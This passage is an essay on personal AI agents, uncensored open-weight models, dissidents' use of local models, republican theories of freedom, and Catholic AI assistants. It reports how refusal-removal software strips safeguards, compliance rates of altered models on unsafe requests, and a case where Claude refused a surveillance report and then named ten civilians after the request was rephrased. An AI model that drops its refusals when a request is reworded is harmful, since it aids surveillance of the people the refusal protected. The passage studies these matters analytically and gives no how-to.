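Two personal agents that OpenAI and Meta launched in September 2026 already deal with third parties. OpenAI's agents, called dots, each have their own cloud computer and browser. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls a dot "an extension of you", and that while its user is busy, a dot reads her apps to find ways to help but doesn't change anything in them. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that notices a price cut on a TV its user has just bought and starts a refund request once she approves. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent,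 at Dev Day* (2026) reports that the journalist Casey Newton's dot turned down a radio show's request and answered his bookkeeper's questions.

Constantin (2026), in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*, writes that Muse "books, buys and negotiates". NPR's *AI agents can save you money* (2026) describes a retired man in Houston who asked Muse to clear out his old emails. Muse also found him a way to save $50. Muse is free, and Meta plans to fund it by taking a cut of transactions. Azhar (2026), in *Your agent, whose interests?*, sees a possible conflict of interest. Under that plan, Meta would earn nothing when Muse advises a user to keep her money.

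Users also need businesses to cooperate with their agents. Le Recul's *Meta Muse* (2026) reports that Amazon barred Muse from its store, while Expedia joined. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) argues that people who may use a service themselves should normally be able to send an agent instead, and that platforms should restrict agents only to prevent concrete harms. In return, the paper argues, an agent should state its purpose and identify the person it acts for.

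Honesty seems the least an agent owes the people it deals with. If a dot is an extension of its user, it owes the bookkeeper the same honesty the user does. It may bargain hard, as a human broker may, but it shouldn't invent a rival offer. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that legal frameworks for AI models that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet".

Users have a reason to resist disclosing that their agents are AI, because disclosure can cost them money. All 2,234 participants in the experiment by Godazgar and colleagues were human, but the researchers told players that some of the others were AI. In mixed groups, players labeled as AI earned about 18% less. Telling the others that the AI was acting for a human barely changed the gap. A user who bargains with people therefore gains if her agent passes for human and loses if hers is the only agent identified as AI. When all three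 players were labeled as AI, they earned nearly as much as groups with no AI labels, so a disclosure rule would cost users less as more of the people they deal with also send agents.

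## Who wants uncensored models and what the demand shows

OpenAI's dots and Meta's Muse act for their users only within limits that their providers set. Someone who rejects those limits can run an open-weight model at home with most of its refusals removed, and developers have published thousands of these uncensored models. They come closer than any commercial assistant to unlimited user sovereignty. The case for user sovereignty assumes that people reasonably disagree about values, but not every reason for wanting an uncensored model reflects such a disagreement. A novelist whose assistant won't write a murder scene may reasonably disagree with its provider, while a man who wants help emptying his grandmother's bank account has no objection that anyone needs to respect.

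### Eric Hartford's case

The developer Eric Hartford gave one of the best-known defenses of uncensored models in a 2023 essay. He argued that every group, whatever its politics or religion, deserves its own model. He also complained that refusals block lawful work, such as writing fiction in which characters do terrible things. Finally, he argued that a computer should obey its owner. When he asks his own model a question, he wrote, "I want an answer, I do not want it arguing with me."

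The complaint about fiction is the easiest to accept, but it only supports reducing mistaken refusals, which a provider could do while keeping other refusals in place. Ownership is a good reason to object to a machine that works against its owner, but it does not settle what the owner may do to other people. For example, Irene's ownership of a drum kit does not settle whether she may play it while Hal is trying to sleep.

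Hartford's argument about groups is the most ambitious because it starts from reasonable disagreement. But a model for Catholics or for socialists would have to reflect what that group cares about, and removing refusals does not train a model to do that.

### Counting models and downloads

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) gives the fullest count of uncensored models. Between January 2024 and early March 2026, people published 3,471 original ones on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. Others repackaged them into 8,164 compressed versions, which run more easily on ordinary computers. The researchers also found 1,643 public applications that use or recommend an uncensored model. Of these, 37% were general chatbots, 16% were cybersecurity tools and 16% were for document processing.

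They classified 411 of the applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. They had no category for harmless applications, so a program that sorts someone's documents at home would count as ambiguous. The malicious category covered hacking and fraud, but also content that exploits the absence of safety guardrails, which might include lawful erotica. A single AI model classified the applications, and nobody checked its results against human judgments. The true share of malicious applications could be well above or below a quarter.

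These models do what their makers advertise. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) gave unsafe requests to 20 altered models and five ordinary ones. The ordinary models complied with 18.8% of the requests on average and the altered ones with 74.1%. The journal version, published a month later, revised these figures to 19.2% and 80.0%. The later figures are probably better because Sokhansanj had switched to a different AI model to judge the replies. Its ratings of compliance matched his own 99.7% of the time, compared with 89% for the first model.

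Sokhansanj based some of the "unsafe" requests on Chinese regulations, including rules about socialist values and social stability. Some of the extra compliance may therefore come from answering political questions that many people outside China would consider legitimate.

Downloads are the closest thing to a measure of demand. By September 2025, Hugging Face had recorded 43.1 million downloads of the models in Sokhansanj's sample, not much more than the 38.4 million for a single popular ordinary model. Downloads can also overstate or understate the number of users. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, explain that Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files, including those from bots and automated tests. But a company can also download a model once and serve thousands of people with it.

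The number of models is an even worse guide to demand. Before November 2025, developers released about 89 original uncensored models a month. Software that automated the work then came out, and the rate rose to about 338. The rate may have risen because the models became easier to make, not because people wanted them more.

### Reasons for wanting one

Nobody can watch what people ask a model that runs on their own computers. But asking what else would satisfy these users can separate some of their reasons for wanting an uncensored model.

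| Reason | Would an ordinary open-weight model at home do? | Would a commercial assistant that refuses less do? |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy or offline use | Yes | No |
| Mistaken refusals | Sometimes | Yes |
| Sexual fiction | Rarely | Yes |
| Distrust of a provider's politics | If its maker's politics suit the user | If the user trusts its provider |
| Ownership | Partly, since it still refuses its owner | No |
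| Crime | Rarely | Rarely, and the provider might notice |

The best evidence on motives comes from *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum for people who run models themselves. Members wanted control over their models, privacy, offline access and lower costs. One objected to sending personal data to "some American company that's getting rich off my data." Another used a model in therapy and needed to keep patients' information on the premises. In a survey described in *PrivacySIM* (2026), people who ran their own models reported sharing most kinds of personal information with a model more often than other users did, which suggests that they felt safer doing so.

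But these are reasons to run a model locally, and the therapist could use a local model that still has all its refusals. The popularity of local AI therefore doesn't prove that people want uncensored AI. Forum members are also enthusiasts, and the study does not show how common each motive is among everyone who downloads an uncensored model.

Some people want uncensored models because other models mistakenly refuse their requests. Forum members used uncensored models to write horror stories, for example. Providers have an incentive to refuse too much, since a harmful answer may make the news and a mistaken refusal usually doesn't. According to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), security researchers and people trying to catch criminals also have legitimate uses for models without guardrails, and police may use them to simulate terrorist attacks.

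Demand for sexual content is hard to measure. Only 92 of the applications that 10a Labs found, about 6%, were specifically for sexual role-play or stories, and few people had bookmarked them. These figures probably understate the interest, because someone who wants an erotic story can ask any general uncensored chatbot for one. Members of the Reddit forum also mentioned erotic role-play. Many participants in OpenAI's survey wanted the same thing, which the company promised to adults and then shelved. To that extent, uncensored models meet a lawful demand that a large provider had recognized.

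For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics monitored requests to image tools on Hugging Face and found that 73% were sexual. Of those, 83% were to undress or sexualize a person, or about three in five of all requests. Almost all of the targets were women, and some were children. Users of public image tools may differ from people who run a chatbot at home, so these figures can't be applied to uncensored language models. But they do show that in at least one place, most of the demand for sexual content was for abuse of real people.

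Political distrust has some basis as well. Slashdot's *New Free Speech Concern* relays an Associated Press report on a study by Meta's Oversight Board, which asked ten commercial models to write pamphlets criticizing world leaders and governments. The models were more than twice as likely to refuse when the target was a restrictive leader or government. If a model refuses to write a pamphlet about the king for a Thai student, she could reasonably suspect that the company is protecting its business in Thailand. The company might answer that it is protecting her from arrest, but she would still have reason to want to make that decision herself.

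*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) notes that criminals increasingly use uncensored models to run services they sell to other criminals. Michigan Public mentions a cybercrime forum where one user wanted an AI to make scam calls and another recommended software for removing refusals. Someone in a chat room for Islamic State supporters claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives for an attack. These anecdotes do not show how common such uses are. But one criminal can run a scam against thousands of people, so the share of users who are criminals is a poor measure of the harm.

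The evidence indicates that much of the demand is for lawful things that providers could offer without abandoning their bounds, and that some is for harmful uses that no provider could legitimately serve. It does not support ranking the reasons for this demand by how common they are.

### What is left when the refusals go

Removing refusals changes little about what an AI recommends, emphasizes or trades off. The student who asks whether to take the accounting job at home would probably get much the same advice from an uncensored model as from the original, because the original never refused her. If the original tended to put fulfillment ahead of family, the uncensored version probably does too.

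In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about political figures. They distinguished hard censorship, such as a refusal or a canned reply, from soft censorship, in which a model answers but leaves out or plays down something important. They found both, mostly in ways that suited the provider's home audience, though a model rarely showed both at once. Removing refusals gets rid of the hard kind, but the soft kind can survive and is harder to notice, because an answer that leaves out a massacre may seem complete.

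The alternative to an American company's values is often a Chinese company's. Of the uncensored models and related files that 10a Labs found, 38% were based on Chinese models. A user who chooses one to escape Silicon Valley's opinions may get a model that leaves out things they don't expect.

An uncensored model also keeps its original tone. Samuel Hunter, who directs academic research at a counterterrorism center in Nebraska, told Michigan Public that some altered models respond enthusiastically to plans for violence, with lines like "Oh, what a great idea to create this bomb". Companies train assistants to be warm and eager because that suits requests for recipes and cover letters. Without the refusals, the model responds to every other request with the same eagerness. Few users would choose an assistant that cheers on whatever they propose, and OpenAI withdrew a milder version of that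 behavior from GPT-4o.

A user may want some refusals. A man who has given up gambling might tell his assistant never to help him find a betting site, however he asks. A model altered to comply may be worse at following that instruction. Sokhansanj also found that altered models produced more errors and nonsense than ordinary ones, perhaps because the alteration had made them less stable.

Defenders reasonably reply that each group could start from an uncensored model and add its own values and limits. A seminary might train one to discuss sin frankly, and a crisis line might add refusals stricter than any company's. This is possible, and it would give Hartford's argument about groups some substance. But the group's values would come from the added training. Removing refusals is at most a first step, and the model would still have habits from the original company's training.

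One developer of software for removing refusals told the news site Transformer that the process "turns a model into an answering machine". That is a fair description, but always answering is itself a value, one that puts compliance ahead of candor, caution and the interests of everyone outside the conversation. Some users do want that ordering, and an uncensored model suits them well.

### A few people choose for many

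Most people who use an uncensored model did not alter it themselves. In Sokhansanj's data, five of 1,303 accounts served 60.6% of the recorded downloads, and 20 accounts served 85.8%. 10a Labs found that three accounts produced 52% of the compressed versions.

These figures make control over what the models do look more concentrated than it is, because some of the largest accounts mainly repackage other people's work. At least 1,055 accounts had published original uncensored models, and 61% of them had published only one. The busiest repackager also takes requests from the public and has had about 3,000 discussions about them. These requests fit William Harold Hutt's idea of consumer sovereignty, in which consumers direct what producers make.

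Choices narrow again when people build applications. One family of models is used in 30% of the 1,643 applications, mainly because a popular library of ready-to-run models offers it by default. Someone who opens a chatbot built on that family is relying on the developer's choice, and the developer probably took the model that was easiest to install. Defaults are as powerful here as in ChatGPT, although fewer people know who set them.

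People who alter models also tend to explain less. OpenAI publishes the rules it wants its models to follow, so users who dislike a rule can at least find it, but about a fifth of the original uncensored models carry no indication of how they were altered. In the first version of Sokhansanj's test, the altered models complied with 35% to 96% of the unsafe requests, depending on the model, and they complied much less often with requests for biased content than with other kinds. Sokhansanj suggests that the people who altered them may have cared less about permitting bias. A user who expected a model with no limits would still get one with limits set by someone else.

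People who download an uncensored model can delete it, try another or alter it again, so it is not imposed on them as a law would be. Skilled users can have the final say over the model's values. Everyone else is choosing among rival products, with more options than the commercial market offers but less information about each. Their choice gives a model's values about as much authority as picking Grok over ChatGPT gives Grok's.

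### Does demand make anything legitimate?

Frank Fetter compared each penny spent in a market to a vote. Most uncensored models are free to download, so a download is even weaker evidence than a purchase of how much a person wants the model.

User sovereignty rests on a person's authority over her own affairs, which does not depend on how many other people want the same thing. Even a perfect count of demand would therefore not help much. A woman who wants to write horror stories on her own laptop has as good a claim to do so if she is the only one in the country as she would if a million others wanted to, while a million people who wanted to defraud pensioners would have no claim at all. Defenders of uncensored models therefore gain little by citing 43 million downloads, and critics who cite the 411 malicious applications have not shown that the horror writer should lose her model.

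Demand for uncensored models may be better evidence against a provider. OpenAI said that society would define the limits on its models. If large numbers of people go to some trouble to avoid those limits, it is reasonable to ask who agreed to them. But evasion alone proves little. Speed limits are legitimate even though many drivers slow down only for speed cameras. It matters more why people object. A provider has to explain a limit that sends adults elsewhere for fiction about invented characters, since that limit protects hardly anyone except the provider, but it owes no explanation to people who go elsewhere for sexual images of their classmates.

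The developer of refusal-removing software gave Michigan Public another argument, which does not depend on numbers. He objected that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable, and warned that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will stay in power permanently. His complaint about the authority of a few firms is strong. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* makes a related case that open development lets many people work on AI that "reflects their needs and values". His warning is weaker, because a government or large company has far more computing power than a person with a laptop, and an unrestricted model of the same quality would not make them equals. Such a model might still help a journalist or a small security team that a provider had turned away.

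### What Hugging Face allows

Demand cannot settle which models should be available, so the decision falls largely to whoever hosts them. Hugging Face's policy requires people to reduce the risk of certain kinds of misuse before they upload anything, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. In November, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in Transformer's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the policy also bans models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code.

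In July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models labeled uncensored or something similar. In early October it removed one that its maker explicitly marketed for cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker found that others with similar marketing remained. The company did not answer questions about why it removed that one. The maker still offered another altered version of the same base model, without the reference to attacks in its name.

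A ban based on what a model is "designed" for spares novelists, but developers can easily avoid it by giving the model a duller name. Hugging Face could instead judge a model by how much it could harm other people. Anthropic found in September that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, could exploit known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, and that it complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests once its safety restrictions were removed. A host has more reason to restrict an uncensored version of a model like that than of one that can barely write a coherent story. This test would still allow small models that can write a convincing scam email.

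Removing models has limited effect once copies exist. One of the three accounts that produced most of the compressed versions disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data, but copies of its models survive elsewhere. In 2025 another model-sharing site, under pressure from payment processors, banned models that generate images of real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users had organized to save the models and upload them to Hugging Face. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* adds that Hugging Face later removed some, but not all, of the models reporters had pointed out. By the test of consent, the payment processors were right to object. But they are an odd authority on what people may do with AI, and they could apply the same pressure to lawful erotica.

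Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but that this differs from giving altered models to everybody. That seems right, because removing the most dangerous models from a popular site would stop some people who are just curious or angry, even if it didn't stop professionals.

Mill considered a similar problem with poisons in *On Liberty*. People can use them for murder but also need them for innocent and useful purposes, and a ban would affect both. He suggested that sellers label poisons as dangerous and could also record each buyer's name and stated purpose. Hugging Face already makes people accept conditions before downloading some models, and it could set stricter ones for the most capable uncensored models. Records of who downloads a model would work less well than records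 of who buys arsenic, because the first person to download it can post a copy where nobody keeps a register. They would also identify people running models that their governments might not want them to have, and dissidents would have the most to fear.

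## Dissidents who run their own models, and freedom from a provider's power

A dissident who plans a protest with ChatGPT has to trust OpenAI with the plan. Alex Gladstein, chief strategy officer of the Human Rights Foundation, which supports activists against authoritarian governments, thinks this could get her killed. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy, November 2026), he points out that the company can read her conversations, that governments can request them, and that spies or rogue employees can steal them. If she runs an open-weight model on her own laptop, no company holds the plan. He concludes that open weights are "the only way" a dissident can use AI without leaking information to the regime.

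### What activists have built, and on whose computers

Over the past year HRF has taught dozens of well-known activists, including the Serbian organizer Srdja Popovic and the Venezuelan opposition leader Leopoldo López, to use personal agents. The activists describe what they want in ordinary language and the agent writes the software. Gladstein has seen them make museums for political prisoners, apps for the families of jailed dissidents, tools for organizing protests more securely, and ways to communicate when the internet goes down. Few activist groups can afford programmers, so agents plausibly help them.

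However, these projects are evidence for AI agents in general, not for local ones. Gladstein calls local AI "the holy grail" and says it is still at an early stage. Anyone can run a small open model on a phone, but he admits that such models "aren't powerful enough" to run the agents activists need. Larger models need a better computer than many activists own.

The Human Rights Foundation's own system offers activists two options besides local models, according to the foundation's *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders* (2026). They can choose a leading corporate model, whose maker can read everything they type, or a model in a "trusted execution environment", a sealed part of a cloud computer that the company running the computer cannot see into. If the seal works, activists can keep a plan private without downloading a model.

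| Where the assistant runs | Who could read the plan | Who could withdraw the assistant | What the activist needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A provider's server | The provider, and anyone who gets its data | The provider | An account |
| An open model on a sealed cloud server | Nobody, if the seal holds | The cloud company, though she could run the same model elsewhere | Trust in the hardware and whoever set it up |
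| An open model on her own computer | Anyone who breaks into or seizes the computer | Nobody at a distance | A powerful computer and some skill |

Even under the last arrangement, an agent that books travel or sends messages has to contact outside services, which keep their own records.

Other organizations support parts of Gladstein's case. *Openness in AI development* (Giandana Gigena, 2026), written for the digital rights group Access Now, argues that openness can increase people's agency over AI. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls AI a crucial tool of repression but says it also helps activists organize and hold governments to account. These claims are general, and evidence that local models have kept particular dissidents safe is hard to find, partly because plans that stay secret leave no public record.

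There is better evidence that providers can see what their users do. *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026) describes a September report in which Anthropic said it had caught state-linked groups, contractors and spyware firms using Claude for surveillance, some of it aimed at exiles. Anthropic could catch them because it can examine how people use Claude, and a company with that ability could also find a dissident.

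### The slave with a kind master

Gladstein's argument is mostly about secrecy. Republican philosophers, whose tradition goes back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American party, have a different argument, which would apply even if no provider ever read or leaked anything. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Philip Pettit defends their idea of freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody has the power to interfere with you at will. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes all his life, but he is still unfree, because he can do so only while his master lets him.

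Isaiah Berlin compared freedom to having open doors, including doors you do not want to use. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who can shut them. Berlin also argued that a prisoner cannot free himself by learning to like prison. By the same reasoning, a user who is content with a provider's power over her assistant is still subject to it.

Suppose Samira, a journalist in exile, has spent a year customizing an assistant on a company's server. It criticizes her drafts bluntly, writes in two languages and remembers which of her sources know each other. The provider has never interfered with it. Under Pettit's definition of domination, the provider still dominates her to the extent that it can interfere at will and with impunity in choices she is otherwise able to make.

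The provider can interfere by softening the criticism with an update, erasing the memory, closing her account or retiring the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) describes how OpenAI cut off Victor Miller, who had used ChatGPT to create a chatbot that would run for mayor. Voters had no say in that decision, though it may have been sensible.

The provider's impunity is a matter of degree. Samira could cancel her subscription, and privacy or contract law might give her a claim. But companies usually reserve the right to change their services, and losing one subscriber costs them almost nothing.

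How much a provider dominates a user also depends on which choices it can interfere with. Pettit cares most about basic liberties such as speech, association and movement. A provider that can change the tone of a man's recipes hardly dominates him, but Samira's provider has power over her reporting, and so does a government that can put pressure on the provider.

Some philosophers object that a power nobody uses takes nothing away from anyone. Hamilton answers with the example of a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window because targeted advertisements might spoil the surprise. He has changed his behavior even though no one has interfered with him. Samira may likewise avoid asking about a general's bank accounts because the question would be on record. Hamilton's answer works only for people who know about the power and fear it. Others doubt that non-domination should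 guide the law at all, and Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, takes up one such challenge from the philosopher Niko Kolodny.

If Samira moves to a model on her own computer, the provider can no longer interfere. Republican political theorists can therefore support user control without assuming that her choices reveal her values or that sales show what companies ought to build. They object to domination, and customers in a market could be dominated even if they were all delighted with their products, so the evidence about flattery and inconsistent ratings does not affect this argument.

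The republican view also explains why some limits on a user do not make her less free. Pettit imagines giving a friend the key to your alcohol cupboard and telling him to return it only on 24 hours' notice. If you ask for it tonight and he refuses, he is following your instructions. An assistant that waits until morning before dropping an instruction does the same if its user chose the delay.

### Why republicans want more than user control

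A slave who could choose a new master every year would still be a slave, and republican political theorists can make the same objection to choice among rival AI products.

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, expect people to find it harder to leave a personal agent than a website, because the agent will have spent years learning about them. They want agents that serve only their users and run on local hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. Hamilton argues that people who quit social media still live under politicians whom the remaining users help to elect.

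Running a model at home avoids the provider, but it takes equipment and skill. HRF had to set up an in-person academy, and it relied on a company called Finite to build its system. An activist who cannot check the software depends on both HRF and Finite. They mean well, but she still depends on their goodwill, as a slave depends on the goodwill of a kind master. Her position is better than the slave's mainly because she can take a copy of an open model and leave, if she knows how.

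Downloaded models, like uncensored ones, also keep the values of their trainers, which are often Chinese companies. The Human Rights Foundation has itself asked what risk activists take by relying on a model from a company under an authoritarian regime. Users can't easily assess this risk. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the full account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

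It is less clear that these leftover values amount to domination. The trainer cannot reach Samira's laptop, so its influence is more like an upbringing than a master's control. But Pettit counts misrepresenting someone's options as interference. A company that deliberately trained a model to leave out a massacre has therefore interfered with everyone who later relies on the model's account, even if the company never touches their copies. Samira can at least compare the model's answer with another model's.

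For other people, the most important republican objection is that an unrestrained user can dominate them. *生成式 AI 用在跨國鎮壓的案例與 AI 業者的因應* (2026), the Chinese edition of the summary of Anthropic's report, mentions a surveillance system that ran entirely on local models. Anthropic closed the accounts of the people behind it but could not switch the system off. They were using the same freedom from a provider that Gladstein wants for dissidents.

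Pettit's account of basic liberties suggests a limit on the use of private models that does not depend on a provider's taste or reputation. He argues that a free society should protect choices that everyone can make at the same time without spoiling them for one another. Everyone can use a private model to write, learn or plan a march. But if everyone could use one to build secret files on their neighbors, nobody could speak or meet without fear.

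Republican theorists still need someone to define and enforce this freedom, and they look to public rules that citizens can contest. Pettit would protect people from private power through measures such as criminal law, consumer law and the right to bring class actions. To stop the state from dominating people in turn, he proposes a "tough-luck test". People who dislike a law should have reason to see it as bad luck, not as the work of a hostile will, because they share equally in controlling the lawmakers.

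OpenAI's bounds do not pass this test. The thousand people it surveyed could only advise it, so a user who dislikes a bound has no share in controlling OpenAI. Hamilton wants users to get explanations of what algorithms recommend and easier ways to override them. More importantly, he wants institutions in which people can challenge the companies, including some that cross national borders.

This remedy works poorly for the people Gladstein has in mind, because it depends on courts and a press free to challenge the powerful. Rules in a provider's home country could help Samira, for example by limiting what the company may hand to foreign governments, but she has no vote there. If her alternative is to wait for her own government to become accountable, a model she can run without anyone's permission is worth far more.

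### Can the threat of leaving keep a provider honest?

Not all republicans distrust markets. In *Exit Left*, Taylor (2017) accepts Pettit's idea of freedom but thinks republicans rely too much on politics to secure it. He follows Adam Smith, who noticed that a tradesman with a hundred or a thousand customers is not absolutely dependent on any of them. Taylor argues that the surest protection for a woman with an abusive husband is being able to leave, and that the possibility that she will may also make him listen to her.

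Taylor would rather help people leave a relationship than have officials supervise it, since officials with wide discretion can abuse that discretion too. He could say that the slave who picks a new master every January is still a slave because he can't leave during the rest of the year, and that someone who can leave easily on any day and has many other places to go is not a slave.

Taylor argues that exit restrains power only if it is legal, affordable and damaging to the party that might abuse that power. Personal AI meets these conditions unevenly.

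Leaving a provider to run one's own model is legal in most democracies, and Mozilla reports that policymakers in Washington considered banning open models in 2026 but decided against it. Under a hostile government, though, the police may treat the model on a dissident's laptop as evidence against her.

Switching between commercial assistants costs little, but the user may lose everything the old one had stored about her. *The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service* (2026) argues that people must be able to change providers without losing this memory. For someone who wants to leave commercial providers altogether, the quality of open models is a smaller obstacle than it used to be. Mozilla estimates that they are about four months behind closed ones. But the cost of a machine that can run the best open models is still a serious barrier.

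Taylor would address such barriers by giving people the means to leave, such as a basic income or vouchers for moving house. The equivalent for AI might be the public access to computing power that Kapoor and colleagues propose, or a publicly built model. Mozilla describes a Swiss model that a public consortium trained on public supercomputers and released with its data and training code.

Dissidents cannot meet the last condition on their own, because they are so few that a large provider would hardly notice if they all left. A mass departure would hurt the provider, and a protest like the one that delayed GPT-4o's retirement might too.

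Taylor also takes a warning from the economist Albert Hirschman. When leaving gets a little easier, the people with the most resources go first, and those who stay lose their most effective complainers. The most vulnerable benefit only when leaving is easy for nearly everyone. AI may now be at the early stage, where leaving is only a little easier. Programmers, who are the most likely to notice that a provider has changed a default, can move to local models, but a schoolteacher on a free plan probably can't.

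Taylor would respond by making it even easier to leave, and that seems right for AI. But his argument supports local models better than it supports competition among providers. Under competition, a provider behaves well because it doesn't want to lose customers. It has little reason to worry about losing Samira, but she doesn't need it to worry if she has her own copy of a model.

The two republican camps could agree on a rule that lets users take an assistant's memory with them when they leave a provider. It would make leaving easier, as Taylor wants, though a public authority would have to enforce it. The rule would not protect the people whom a departing user might harm. They need the law because they never had a relationship with her assistant that they could leave.

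### Should anyone be able to download a powerful model?

Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. This protects Samira from her provider, but *Beyond the Binary* (2026) counts it among the risks of open weights, along with the ease of getting around a model's safeguards. *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of an *MIT Technology Review* article, notes that Anthropic screens requests to its closed models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut down accounts. A downloaded model has no such screening unless its user adds it.

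Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, does not want a general ban on open weights. According to *Who Guards the Model?*, a post in the newsletter Compound Security Unlocked, he has said that open models without dangerous capabilities could be a public good. Anthropic wants controls on advanced chips and on large-scale copying of American models, along with rigorous testing of what models can do.

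Defenders of open weights reply that restrictions would concentrate power. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute told *MIT Technology Review* that preventing this is the clearest argument for open models. An open letter hosted by Microsoft (2026) calls for Americans to have more control over the technology they rely on, and Gladstein says more than 150 companies signed it. *America Should Out-Open China*, from the cryptocurrency advocacy group Coin Center, concedes that open AI will help criminals as well as dissidents, but argues that the government can commandeer a system that has a central operator.

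Gladstein thinks AI helps dissidents more than dictators. Dictators already employ investigators and public relations firms, he argues, so an AI that does this work adds little to their power but much to a small group's. Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen (2026), in *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression*, give reasons to doubt this. Surveillance of exiles used to require people with language skills, trained analysts and software engineers, and Anthropic's cases suggest that AI can replace some of them. In one case, a system automatically reviewed 15 to 30 or more foreign news reports a day. Repressive states were short of skilled labor too, so they may gain more than Gladstein expects.

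Those cases also show that central control is an imperfect safeguard. In one of them, Claude refused to write a surveillance report, then produced guidance naming ten civilians after the user rephrased the request. Still, Anthropic eventually closed the accounts, and nobody could have cut off people who used only a downloaded model.

The disagreement is narrower than the slogans suggest, because a limit on the most dangerous capabilities might take very little away from a dissident. She can plan a march without a model that knows how to make a virus. The limit would be harder to draw for software, since an agent that can build a secure messaging app may also be good at finding security holes in one. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel think technical safeguards, better preparation and new standards could reduce the danger without ending open release.

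Whoever sets the limit should not profit from it. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Nvidia, whose chief executive is a leading champion of open models, sells the chips that run them. A public body could test models before release and publish the reasons for its decisions, so that security researchers and human rights groups could challenge them. Its decisions would affect only future models, so Samira could keep the models already on her laptop. Gladstein wrote in July that the latest open models were all an activist needed.

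## Religious assistants and the claim that values belong to communities

Many religious believers want an assistant that follows their tradition, because they do not regard its teachings as theirs to adjust, whereas a dissident who runs a model on her own laptop wants one that follows only her. Several developers and religious bodies have built assistants for these believers. Communitarian philosophers would say that the believers understand values better than liberals do, which challenges the premise that an adult's choices are the best guide to her values.

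### Magisterium AI and its library

Matthew Harvey Sanders, a Canadian entrepreneur and Catholic convert, launched Magisterium AI in 2023 through his private company, Longbeard. It answers questions about Catholic teaching and cites its sources. ("Magisterium" means both the Church's authority to teach and the body of its teaching.) According to Forbes' *This Startup Is Building ChatGPT For Catholics*, it relies on Gemini and GPT models, so Google and OpenAI shaped its behavior before Longbeard added any theology.

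Longbeard chooses the documents the assistant uses, though users can suggest additions. When the assistant launched, Religion News Service's *Artificial Intelligence Program Poised To Shake up Catholic Education, Doctrine* reported that it used only official Church documents and that a priest who teaches philosophy in Rome chaired its advisory board. The library has since grown from 3,600 documents to more than 32,000 and now includes works by theologians and saints.

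According to company figures in Ang's *Magisterium AI in Theological Inquiry and Religious Education* (2025), about 510,000 people had used the assistant at least once by late April 2025, but only 353 had paid accounts. That July, the company claimed up to 100,000 users a month, according to the Washington Post's *A Catholic AI app promises answers for the faithful. Can it succeed?* (2025). This audience is tiny compared with ChatGPT's, but priests and teachers who use the assistant for homilies and lessons pass its answers on to others.

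Ang tested how the assistant handles conflicts within Catholic teaching. For example, Thomas Aquinas thought it praiseworthy to kill a man who endangers the community, while the Catechism now calls the death penalty inadmissible. The assistant explained the change as a development of doctrine, helped by modern ways of keeping the public safe. Asked whether priests who are not bishops can ordain others, it acknowledged that popes had occasionally let abbots do so. ChatGPT answered that such ordinations were invalid, though the Church has never declared them so. Evidently, a specialized library doesn't have to make an assistant more dogmatic.

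In *The dangers of letting AI represent Catholic teaching*, a Religion News Service columnist asked a Catholic AI assistant three times what the Church teaches about women deacons. It replied that "the Church definitively teaches that women cannot be ordained deacons", citing two articles from a conservative journal, although the Church was still debating the matter. A Catholic might dismiss a slanted answer from ChatGPT, but she could easily accept one from a Catholic assistant as final.

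Users cannot always keep a document in the library out of an answer either. Ang describes a user who asked for an account of blessings that left out *Fiducia Supplicans*, a 2023 Vatican document that allows priests to bless same-sex couples. The assistant cited it anyway. Ang treats this as a fault and recommends better filters, which a scholar comparing older texts would need. But the document is part of what the Church teaches about blessings, even if a Catholic asking about that teaching dislikes it, and a bishop might approve of the assistant citing it against her wishes.

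Sanders insists that the AI has no teaching authority. He compares it to a law library rather than a judge, according to Catholic Stand's *“Magisterium” is a Library and a Catholic ChatGPT*. The comparison is partly fair, but a library that stocked mostly one side's commentaries would still influence the verdicts. Ang would rank newer documents above older ones, and traditionalists would probably object to that even though it seems like a technical search rule.

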